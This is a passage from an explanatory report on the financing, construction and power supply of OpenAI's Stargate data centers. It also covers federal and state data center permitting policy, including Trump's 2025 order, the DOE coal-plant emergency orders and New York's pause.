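Trump appeared with Larry Ellison of Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Trump (2025) said in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* that a new company called Stargate would invest "$500 billion at least" and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". He offered to "help a lot through emergency declarations" so that the companies could easily generate electricity at their own sites.

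OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the companies' founding statement, spread the $500 billion over four years, with deployment of $100 billion to begin "immediately". It promised "hundreds of thousands" of jobs and "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". It gave no figure for power. The 10 GW target appeared in OpenAI's later announcements, which described it as part of the January commitment.

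Son told Trump, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won." But Ellison had said a few minutes earlier that the first data centers were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline based on satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024, five months before the election. The Washington Post reported that the companies had worked on the deal for months before Trump won. The election may have affected the amount promised. Son had offered $100 billion in December, Trump had asked for $200 billion, and Son returned with $500 billion.

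### Who owns and finances Stargate

Stargate had four initial shareholders: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm based in Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2025). SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. The Information, a technology news site, reported that SoftBank and OpenAI would each invest $19 billion for a 40 percent stake, and Oracle and MGX would invest $7 billion each. That makes $52 billion, or about a tenth of the promised total. The rest would come mainly from debt, and also from outside investors.

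With so little equity, lenders carry much of the risk. If owners put up $10 of every $100 and borrow the rest, a 15 percent fall in the value of the project wipes out their $10 and leaves the lenders $5 short. AI chips can lose that much value in a year, so the lenders depend more on steady payments from a tenant than on the equipment's resale value.

Most of the construction has used a different structure from the one the four partners announced. Each site has a developer that puts up the buildings and a company that owns the chips, and OpenAI uses the compute. According to plans that Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) collected in April, Oracle or SoftBank, rather than the joint venture, would own the hardware at all seven US sites.

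| Site | Planned power | Developer | Chip owner | Main power source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe | Oracle | grid and on-site gas |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Vantage | Oracle | on-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | on-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SB Energy (SoftBank) | SoftBank | mostly new plants funded by SB Energy |
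| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Vantage | Oracle | grid |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Related Digital | Oracle | grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | grid |

Stargate's finances therefore depend heavily on Oracle. In September 2026 Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn. Nearly half came from a single contract with OpenAI, according to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026). To fulfill such contracts, Oracle spends far more than its operations bring in, with capital spending of $55.7 billion against $32.0 billion from operations in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up*. Oracle raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity that year, and The Next Web reported that it had become the largest non-financial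 issuer in Bloomberg's index of high-grade US corporate bonds.

Oracle had $248 billion in additional lease commitments in November 2025, according to a company filing quoted by TechRadar. Nearly all were for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years, which is longer than anyone can forecast demand. Because servers need replacing every few years, Oracle will have to fill each building with new chips several times before its lease ends.

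### The money and power behind Abilene

The Abilene campus consists of eight nearly identical buildings. Epoch AI estimates that each holds about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, draws 103 MW for its computers and costs $3.9 billion, including the chips.

1. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, develops the campus in a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists Lancium, a Texas developer of power-rich sites, among the partners. By May 2025, JPMorgan Chase had agreed to lend $2.3 billion.
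2. Oracle leases the buildings and fills them with chips. At the usual 80 percent share, this equipment would account for roughly $25 billion of Abilene's $31.2 billion.
3. Electricity arrives through a 200 MW substation from 2022, which the developers expanded in 2024, and a newer 1 GW substation. The grid supply includes local wind power, and a gas plant with ten turbines stands next to the second building.
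4. At full capacity, the computers draw 824 MW and the whole campus about 1.2 GW. The overhead is high partly because Abilene circulates its cooling water in a closed loop, which saves water but takes more electricity than evaporating it, especially in a Texas summer.
5. OpenAI pays Oracle for the compute, using money from its customers and investors. Oracle uses those payments to cover its rent and its debts, and the developers use the rent to repay their lenders.

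Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told analysts in September that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene, according to 龙玥's account of the call in *甲骨文电话会*. Epoch AI now ranks the campus as the third-largest AI data center in the world by computing power draw, behind a SpaceXAI site in Memphis and an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan in early 2026 and moved that capacity to other locations. Microsoft then took the neighboring 900 MW site. This was a good outcome for Crusoe, which found another tenant within months. The change also suggests that OpenAI's plans can shift quickly while a town is still preparing for them.

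### Promises and delivery

Stargate started slowly. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said within a day of the announcement that the partners did not have the money, which Altman denied. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that the venture had not started and had raised nothing toward the $500 billion. It blamed market uncertainty, US trade policy and doubts about the value of AI hardware. The Abilene site was well advanced by then, with Oracle installing the first racks in June, but it was financed separately.

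On September 23, 2025, OpenAI announced five more sites, in Shackelford, Milam and Doña Ana counties, in Lordstown, and in an unnamed place in the Midwest. It said the program now had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment for the next three years, and that it would secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI later added a site in Michigan.

| Date | Capacity announced | Sites under construction | Computers running at Abilene | Money promised or contracted | Estimated cost of working buildings |
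|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 GW, by OpenAI's later account | Abilene | none | $500 billion in four years | none |
| September 2025 | nearly 7 GW | Abilene, Shackelford, Milam | 103 MW | over $400 billion in three years | $3.9 billion |
| April 2026 | over 9 GW | seven | 206 MW | $500 billion | $7.8 billion |
| September 2026 | over 9 GW, plus 10 GW in southern Ohio | seven, plus southern Ohio | 618 MW | OpenAI's contract is nearly half of Oracle's $664 billion backlog | $23.4 billion |
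| November 2026 | unchanged | unchanged | 824 MW, the last 206 MW unconfirmed | unchanged | $31.2 billion |

After 22 of the 48 months, the program has finished about 12 percent of the promised 10 GW, counting Abilene's full 1.2 GW, and the finished buildings account for about 6 percent of the money. These figures understate progress because they leave out spending on unfinished sites, and because large campuses deliver most of their capacity late. Epoch AI judged in April that there was still enough time to finish by 2029.

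Dollar figures are a poor measure of Stargate, and power in operation is a better one. Abilene cost about $26 billion per gigawatt of total power, whereas the January promise works out at $50 billion per gigawatt. *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian-language report, puts the price of the New Mexico site at $165 billion, or about $75 billion per gigawatt. Newer chips may explain part of the gap, but companies can also include later generations of equipment in one total and leave them out of another.

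By that test, nearly everything depends on sites that had delivered no capacity by the end of summer. *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026) reports that an analyst asked Oracle in September about delays in Wisconsin and New Mexico. Magouyrk replied that Shackelford and Michigan had not delivered capacity that quarter either. He said that large sites open in phases and that it is a "bad plan" to rely on meeting every deadline.

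The New Mexico site looks the most doubtful. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026) reported in July that the research firm SemiAnalysis expected a delay of one or two years because of trouble getting gas to the site's fuel cells. Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said in September that the company knew of no sign of a delay against its outlook for the fiscal year. Both could be right, because that outlook runs only to May 2027 and the site is not due for completion until late 2028.

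In August, OpenAI took a 20-year lease on a campus in southern Ohio that is larger than the other seven together. SB Energy will own and operate the data centers, which will stand on the grounds of a former uranium plant. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, the first 800 MW are due in 2028 and construction is due to end in 2032. If this campus counts toward Stargate, the program has doubled its target, but most of the new capacity would arrive after the four years that Son promised Trump would fall "within your term".

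OpenAI expects the same project, 10 GW in Ohio, to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones. If the original 10 GW needed a roughly similar workforce, it would employ well under half of the 100,000 people that Trump announced, most of them only during construction. Jobs at suppliers could raise the total, but by how much depends heavily on which jobs a company counts.

### What the president's support was worth

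Trump gave the partners publicity and presented their investment as a national achievement, which probably helped them. Governors and county officials had a reason to compete for the sites, and lenders could expect a friendly federal government for four years. Trump also offered to let companies generate their own power, which the developers wanted. At least three of the seven sites use on-site gas power to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

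He offered no federal money, and he could not offer the permits that have mattered most, because state and local governments issue them. Texas, whose Republican leaders support the industry, stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months this fall. It issued the permit for Shackelford County on November 19, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). The permit allows 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW and replaces one for 709 MW, which would have covered less than half of the campus's needs. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during her campaign that she would pause all data center permits until the state had new safeguards. Oracle was still seeking an air permit in New Mexico in September, and Lordstown has banned future data centers.

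The public got little in return for the endorsement. In the founding statement, the partners called Stargate a strategic capability for the nation, but they did not offer the government an ownership share or reserved computing time, or commit to reporting progress. The statement describes the infrastructure as "for OpenAI", and universities and rival developers have no claim on it. Congress did not vote on the venture because it involved no federal spending. At the White House announcement, reporters first asked about pardons for people convicted over the January 6 riot.

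### What outsiders can find out

Much of what the public knows about Abilene comes from documents that the companies filed for other reasons. Crusoe's air permit application contained blueprints of the first two buildings, and a Texas building filing gave an expected completion date for the second. Epoch AI combines these documents with satellite images. Its researchers count and measure the cooling units visible on each building to estimate how much power the computers inside can use.

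Epoch AI's method works well, but its dates for individual buildings can be off by a month or two. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were running. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which is two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its date for the other two to late May. Oracle's figures support the overall count. It had delivered 42 percent of the campus by June and 75 percent by September. That increase of 33 percentage points equals about 132,000 of the campus's 400,000 chips, and Oracle told analysts that it had delivered 131,000 there that quarter.

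Securities law requires Oracle, as a listed company, to publish its debts, leases and capital spending. But Oracle can report them as totals, and its September results don't mention Abilene or name OpenAI, the customer behind almost half the backlog. Cape Fear Advisors point out that disclosure rules permit this vagueness. OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts while its shares are unlisted. An analyst told SiliconANGLE (2026) in June that OpenAI's deals would face far more scrutiny after a listing, and that this could complicate matters for Oracle.

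Under Texas law, a city or county must vote on a property tax abatement in a public meeting, but the applicant's description of its business and equipment stays confidential until both sides have signed the agreement. Before the vote, when objections could still affect the decision, residents may not know what the company will install, though they can read the terms after the signing.

The price OpenAI pays Oracle and the conditions under which either company could end the deal are still private. These terms would determine who loses money if demand falls.

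### Who would pay if demand fell short

The companies argue that private investors put up the money and will take the losses. The record supports much of this. Oracle's shares fell 22 percent between January and early September 2026, while the broader market rose about 11 percent, so its shareholders have already lost money over doubts about OpenAI. Oracle also passes some of the risk to its customers. It said in March that customers in most of its large new AI contracts either pay for the chips in advance or supply their own, so it does not expect to borrow more for those contracts.

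In southern Ohio, Nvidia has taken on part of the risk by guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW of capacity. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the loss in value. SB Energy also plans to build a $33 billion power plant for the campus instead of relying on the existing supply.

If OpenAI left Abilene now, another tenant would probably take the space. Oracle said that 97.9 percent of its GPUs were in use in the summer quarter and that it had renewed or resold expiring contracts, mostly for chips at least four years old, at prices 20 percent higher. Replacement tenants would be harder to find in a general downturn. OpenAI's failure would itself put gigawatts of compute on the market, and it would hurt Nvidia's sales just as Nvidia's guarantees came due.

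Critics reply that the public shares the risk without having agreed to it. Tax breaks are the clearest example. The typical rate in the Carnegie model is $338 million per 100 MW, which would give a site of Abilene's size about $2.8 billion, or 9 percent of its cost. Taxpayers don't get that back if the tenant leaves early, unless the local government has negotiated a refund. Savers also bear some of the risk, since pension funds and insurers hold the kind of corporate bonds that Oracle sells.

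Some critics also expect a bailout. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help finance AI chips, then withdrew the remark within hours. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal rescue. No such guarantee exists, but lenders know that a government would find it harder to let a project fail after calling it vital to national security.

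The largest shared cost may be electricity. A utility that builds lines and power plants for one campus recovers the money over decades, and if the campus closes or uses less power than planned, other customers can end up paying. Generating power from gas on site avoids most of this problem but brings engines and exhaust to the neighborhood. At sites that use the grid, such as those in Wisconsin and Michigan, the risk to other customers depends on the contract that state regulators approve, including how long the data center must keep paying for power it no longer uses.

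OpenAI responded on November 5, 2026, two days after midterm elections in which data centers had become an issue. It promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it "owns and operates", in the words of EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). It also proposed rules to protect residents regardless of who builds a data center. The promise to pay does not cover the seven Stargate sites or the southern Ohio campus, because other companies own those sites.

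## The 2025 federal order on data center permits and emergency electricity powers

Federal agencies control land, loans and some permits, although President Trump could not grant the state and local permits that Stargate's developers needed. On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, he signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order is meant to shorten federal environmental reviews for large AI data centers, open federal land to them and find them financial support. It also revoked a January 2025 order by President Biden that had offered federal land on stricter terms.

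Since May 2025 the Department of Energy has used emergency powers to stop coal plants from closing, and it has pressed federal regulators to speed up grid connections for data centers. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that the first coal order was unlawful.

### Which projects qualify

A data center falls under the order if it needs more than 100 MW of new electric load for AI, roughly the size of one of the eight buildings at Abilene. The order also covers what such data centers depend on, including power lines, gas pipelines, transformers, power plants and chips, and the factories that make this equipment. Any of these becomes a "qualifying project" by meeting one of four tests:

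- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

Every data center that fits the definition automatically passes the 100 MW test, so the tests matter only for the supporting projects, where they are loose. A short gas pipeline can qualify if one of four cabinet members picks it, and the order sets no criteria for that choice and does not define protecting national security. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watt's Next?* (2025) calls this "a broad net". The order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment and other "dispatchable baseload" supplies, meaning plants that can run on demand, but not wind or solar.

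### How an environmental review works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major federal action" before they take it. Issuing a permit, leasing land and funding a project can all count. The study takes one of three forms.

1. With a categorical exclusion, the agency has already found that a type of action, such as routine maintenance, normally has no significant effect. It checks for unusual circumstances and goes ahead, usually without asking the public.
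2. An environmental assessment is a short study of whether the effects could be significant. Congress limited it in 2023 to 75 pages and one year. If the answer is no, the review ends there.
3. An environmental impact statement is the full study. The agency announces it, invites comments, compares the project with alternatives (including not building it) and publishes its findings before it decides. The limits are 150 pages and two years, with extensions for difficult cases.

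The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that about 95 percent of reviews were exclusions and fewer than 1 percent were full statements. Full statements take the longest, and those that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, according to the White House.

Under NEPA, an agency can approve a harmful project as long as it has studied the harm. Opponents can sue over an inadequate study, and a judge can send it back. These suits have become harder to win since May 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should defer substantially to agencies on what a study should cover.

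A company that builds on private land with its own money and stays out of wetlands may not need a federal review. State and local authorities then decide whether to permit the project, which limits how much the July order can speed up permitting.

### What a qualifying project can skip

The order gave agencies ten days to list existing exclusions from environmental review that could help qualifying projects. The White House's environmental council was then to coordinate new exclusions, which agencies may establish on "any sufficient basis". An exclusion that covers a data center would replace a review of one or two years with a short check.

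The order also directs the Commerce Department to launch a program of financial support that could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Federal funding can normally trigger a NEPA review, but under the order agencies presume that it does not when it covers less than half of a project's cost. A campus as expensive as Abilene, at $31.2 billion, could therefore receive just under $15.6 billion in federal support without that funding triggering a review.

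A court may reject the half-cost threshold. NEPA exempts funding when the agency has too little control over how the recipient uses it, but the statute sets no percentage. Some federal support would also exceed the threshold. In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. The loan was more than 60 percent of the owner's $1.6 billion cost estimate.

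Projects that still need a review can use FAST-41, a permitting track that Congress created in a 2015 transport law. An agency first refers the project to the federal permitting council, whose director can post it on a public website with a schedule. If it then becomes a "covered project", the agencies involved follow a joint timetable. To qualify, projects usually need to cost more than $200 million and be subject to NEPA, but the order encourages the council to use its discretion for those that don't meet both criteria.

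The remaining provisions replace case-by-case decisions with general ones. Wildlife agencies are to assess ten years of common construction work in a single consultation. A nationwide permit authorizes a type of work in wetlands or rivers in advance, and the Army Corps of Engineers had 180 days to decide whether data centers needed their own. When the Corps renewed these permits in January 2026, it instead named data centers in the existing permit for commercial buildings, which allows the loss of up to half an acre of wetland. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is to revise its rules on air, water and toxic chemicals and find polluted sites that developers could reuse. In September 2025 it announced plans to let companies start building before they have an air permit, but only on parts of a site that emit nothing.

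How much the public loses depends on which route a project takes.

| Route | Public comment on the project | Challenge in court |
|---|---|---|
| Full impact statement | at the start, and on a draft if the agency publishes one | within six years |
| Categorical exclusion | usually none | within six years, mainly over whether the exclusion fits |
| Federal funding under half the cost | none | over whether the agency should have done a review |
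| Nationwide wetland permit | usually none; the Corps takes comments when it renews the permit every five years | mainly against the general permit |
| FAST-41 covered project | 45 to 60 days on a draft impact statement | within two years; for NEPA claims, only by people who commented |
| State and local permits | unchanged | unchanged |

FAST-41 is the best shortcut for public accountability because it keeps the review and adds a published schedule, though its rule on lawsuits penalizes residents who learn of a project late. The exclusions and the funding presumption are worse, since neighbors may not hear about an agency's decision until construction begins.

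The order gives nobody a right to sue over how agencies carry it out. Opponents must instead challenge a specific permit, lease or regulation, and most new EPA regulations still have to go through public comment.

### The conditions in Biden's order

Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), was also meant to speed up construction. It required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites for the most advanced data centers. Agencies were to try to issue all permits by the end of 2025, and the sites were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Developers would have had to accept a long list of conditions in exchange for land and fast permits.

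| | Biden order, January 2025 | Trump order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reach | data centers on leased federal land | AI data centers above 100 MW and supporting projects, on any land |
| Electricity | new clean power matched to the site's use hour by hour | no condition |
| Cost | developers pay for reviews, grid upgrades and land at market value | federal loans, grants and tax incentives |
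| AI security | standards to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | no condition |
| AI safety | agreement with the government on testing models for serious risks | no condition |
| Labor | wages and job standards count in choosing developers | no condition |
| Access to compute | developers plan to offer spare capacity to startups | no condition |
| Public involvement | consultation with tribes, and input from states and communities | no new requirement |

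The Biden order also called for a report on how data centers affect household electricity prices, and for advice on involving the public in decisions about sites. Other laws still provide a few of the lost protections. For example, the military must charge at least market value when it leases land.

Supporters of the July order can fairly argue that the conditions would have slowed construction. Finding enough new clean power to match a gigawatt campus's demand every hour by 2027 would have been very difficult, since new nuclear plants take longer to build and solar needs large batteries to cover the night. But the safety and security terms would have added little delay and are harder to dismiss. A government that considers AI vital to national security has good reason to ask how a tenant on federal land will guard its models. Trump revoked the conditions before the January 2026 target for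 starting construction, so nobody knows how much delay they would have caused.

### Data centers on federal and military land

The Department of Energy was already looking for sites when Trump signed his order. It had identified 16 possible locations in April 2025, and on July 24 it chose four to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. That October the Air Force invited companies to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases, in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee.

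Former nuclear sites often have high-capacity power lines and large areas that the government has already fenced off. The old uranium plant at SB Energy's southern Ohio site used so much electricity that utilities built two large coal plants for it in the 1950s.

Building on federal land may also let a developer avoid a local vote that could have stopped the project elsewhere, because city and county zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government there. If an agency also applies a categorical exclusion, people nearby could lose both the local hearing and the federal one. State pollution permits usually still apply. The July order requires the military to lease land competitively. For Interior and Energy Department sites, it requires agencies to consult industry but has no provision for consulting neighbors.

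### Emergency orders that keep coal plants open

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in West Olive, Michigan, was due to close on May 31, 2025. On May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order it to stay available. The section lets the secretary require a plant to run when he "determines that an emergency exists" (quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*). Earlier secretaries had mostly used this power for short periods during storms and heat waves, often at a grid operator's request.

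Wright has renewed the Campbell order about every 90 days. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) lists similar department orders for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado, and the department has also issued one for a coal plant in Florida. AI is part of the rationale, although none of these plants serves only data centers. In April 2025 Trump signed an order on grid reliability that cited data centers as a cause of rising demand and directed Wright to use section 202(c). The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand* (2026) described the Campbell orders as a response to that demand growth.

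The department argues that the Midwest could run short of power. *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (Department of Energy, 2025) defends its finding that a shortage of electricity and power plants has created an emergency. A department study in July 2025 projected that outages nationwide could rise about a hundredfold by 2030 if plants closed on schedule and few reliable replacements opened. It also found that the risk would rise more than thirtyfold even if no plants closed, so keeping old plants open solves only part of the problem.

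Michigan, Minnesota, Illinois and a group of environmental organizations sued in July 2025. On September 11, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 3–0 against the department, the first defeat for the series of orders, as Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle (2026) reported in *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*.

The court held that section 202(c) applies when a risk of substantial harm requires immediate action by the department rather than by the states, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. "The mere possibility of an electricity supply shortfall" was not enough. The department had not specified how severe a shortfall might be, when and where it might happen, or how likely it was. Michigan's utility regulator and the regional grid operator had both approved the closure,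 and the judges noted that states are largely responsible for making sure there is enough power.

The department asked for a rehearing, arguing that the statute does not require it to defer to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the department, warning that the ruling limited federal powers "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The court has since rejected the request, according to Howland's *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (2026).

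The court struck down the May 2025 order to keep the Michigan coal plant open, but that order had expired more than a year before the ruling. In November 2026 the Department of Energy issued a seventh order keeping the plant open, as Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Courts can't easily review a 90-day order in time when a case takes almost 14 months. The ruling should make the next challenge quicker, because other panels of the same court have to follow it.

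The cost is in dispute. A lawyer for Consumers Energy, the plant's owner, told the court in May 2026 that the orders had cost a net $43 million, Canary Media reported. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026), a statement from lawyers on the winning side, puts the operating cost above $248 million by June, or $642,000 a day, based on the company's financial filings. By November, Walton reported, the company said it had spent more than $300 million. The net figure is probably lower largely because it subtracts income from selling the plant's electricity. Consumers Energy wants to recover its extra costs from customers across the Midwest. It had expected closing the plant to save its own customers $600 million through 2040.

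### Federal rules for connecting data centers to the grid

In October 2025 Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission, to write rules for connecting large electricity users. He proposed giving the federal government authority over transmission-system connections of more than 20 MW, which states and utilities had largely handled.

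FERC took a smaller step. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for data centers and other large users were adequate, or to propose better ones. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) traces the orders largely to Wright's request. The orders did not themselves change any rules, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes. In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) write that the orders gave the administration less than it wanted but keep the operators on a "short leash".

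The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the decision anyway and called "speed-to-power" critical to innovation and national security. It also linked the orders to the president's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which concerns who pays for data centers' electricity.

A data center may be ready before there is enough power for it. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, from New Jersey to Illinois, wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. In October FERC rejected most of this plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A month later PJM proposed to study new power plants and new large users in a single one-year review. Other operators focused on users that can reduce their demand or bring their own supply (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators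 file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

These proceedings are slow but fairly open. The operators' proposals are public, anyone affected can file comments, and the losing side can go to court. The proceedings don't cover most of Texas, whose main grid is outside FERC's control over transmission rates, so they won't help Stargate's three sites there.

### What actually delays data centers

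Both presidents treated delay as a security risk. Biden's order warned that competitors were already racing to lead in AI and that the United States could become dependent on other countries' infrastructure. *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) called domestic construction a "national security imperative." If American companies can't get power at home, they may build abroad, under a foreign government's authority, and any delay gives rivals time to catch up.

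The objection to the July order is that the federal government causes little of the delay in building data centers. Companies wait mainly for electricity, equipment and local approval, which the order barely affects.

| Obstacle | Typical wait | Who controls it | What the July order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection for a new power source | five years on average in 2023 | grid operators and utilities | nothing directly |
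| Large transformer | more than two years | manufacturers | possible loans and faster permits for factories |
| Zoning | varies widely; some towns refuse | cities and counties | nothing, except on federal land |
| Air permit for on-site gas power | varies by state | mostly state agencies | possible changes to federal rules |
| Environmental impact statement | up to two years under the 2023 limit | federal agencies | a shorter review, or none |

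Other evidence supports this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's biggest problem was power and that it could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, the body that monitors the reliability of the North American grid finds that connection delays are complicating its demand forecasts. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones between May 2024 and March 2025. Stargate has also had trouble with gas supply and state air permits.

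None of this measures how many months each obstacle adds, and the waits overlap. Suppose a campus needs 48 months for a grid connection, 30 for transformers and 12 for a federal wetland review. If all three start on the same day, the campus opens after 48 months, and abolishing the review saves no time. The total rises to 60 months if the review has to finish before the utility can start on the power line, and abolishing it then saves a year.

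The government's case is therefore strongest for power lines and pipelines that cross federal land. SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years from proposal to the start of construction in 2023, much of it in federal review. The July order covers transmission lines that data centers depend on. The critics are right that faster federal reviews would make little difference to a typical campus on private land, where FERC's work on grid connections matters more.

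If delay is a security risk, the order's most valuable provision may be the one making transformer factories eligible for federal loans. The loans would address a transformer shortage that delays data centers in every state, without denying nearby residents a hearing. But a new factory takes years to build, and Congress would have to approve any new money.

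## New York's pause on large data centers and the dispute over local consent

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, made New York the first state to pause large data centers. Her Executive Order No. 62 uses permit powers that federal orders had left to the states. It stops the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from processing certain permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. Fifty megawatts is enough to power 25,000 of the chips at Abilene, at about 2 kilowatts per chip.

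Dozens of Republican- and Democratic-led towns and counties had already passed their own moratoriums. Residents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and often to officials who had agreed to keep a company's plans secret. Supporters of building more data centers reply that if every community can refuse one, the United States could lose its lead over China.

### What the order pauses

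New York's pause on large data centers covers only discretionary DEC permits, such as those for building in wetlands, and only applications that the DEC had not declared complete by July 14. Towns can keep issuing their own approvals. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium. It is therefore narrower than the Associated Press story published by ABC11 as *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), which reported that the state would allow no large data centers for up to a year.

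The pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of the whole industry's effects. The department must hold a public hearing and take comments. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). If the study runs late, the pause continues automatically.

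Hochul's main reason for the pause was cost. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", she said at the signing (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The order cites requests for nearly 12 GW of data center connections in the state grid operator's queue as of May 2026. More than 8 GW of those requests were added in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). New York's electricity demand peaks at about 32 GW on a hot summer day. Queues exaggerate demand because developers apply in several places and build in one, but if only a third of the requested capacity were built, the peak would still rise by about 4 GW, or an eighth.

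The study also has to cover water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Some of these goals conflict. The Abilene site, for example, saves water but uses more electricity for cooling. Researchers told Scientific American that whether this is worthwhile depends on which resource is scarcer locally. One of them, the energy-efficiency specialist Jonathan Koomey, considers location the critical question.

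The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. The vote was 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

| | Hochul's order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 MW and above | "large" means 20 MW and above; some rules start at 1 or 5 MW |
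| Length of pause | until the state study is finished | one year |
| Projects already under way | exempt if the DEC had declared the application complete | exempt if construction had started |
| Public hearings | on the statewide study | also on each large project |
| Money for host communities | a model agreement that towns may use | required for certain large projects |
| Who can end it | the governor | the legislature, with a new law |

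The New York State Legislature's *A. 11560* would require the developer to pay for the hearing on its project and explain there how it will reduce harm to the community. Before the hearing, residents would get a notice listing the project's expected energy and water use and the public subsidies.

Assemblymember Anna Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, called the governor's order "a step in the right direction" and welcomed the decision to tie its end to the study. That decision makes the pause open-ended, which is harder for developers to plan around than a one-year pause.

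### President Trump's demand and the months since

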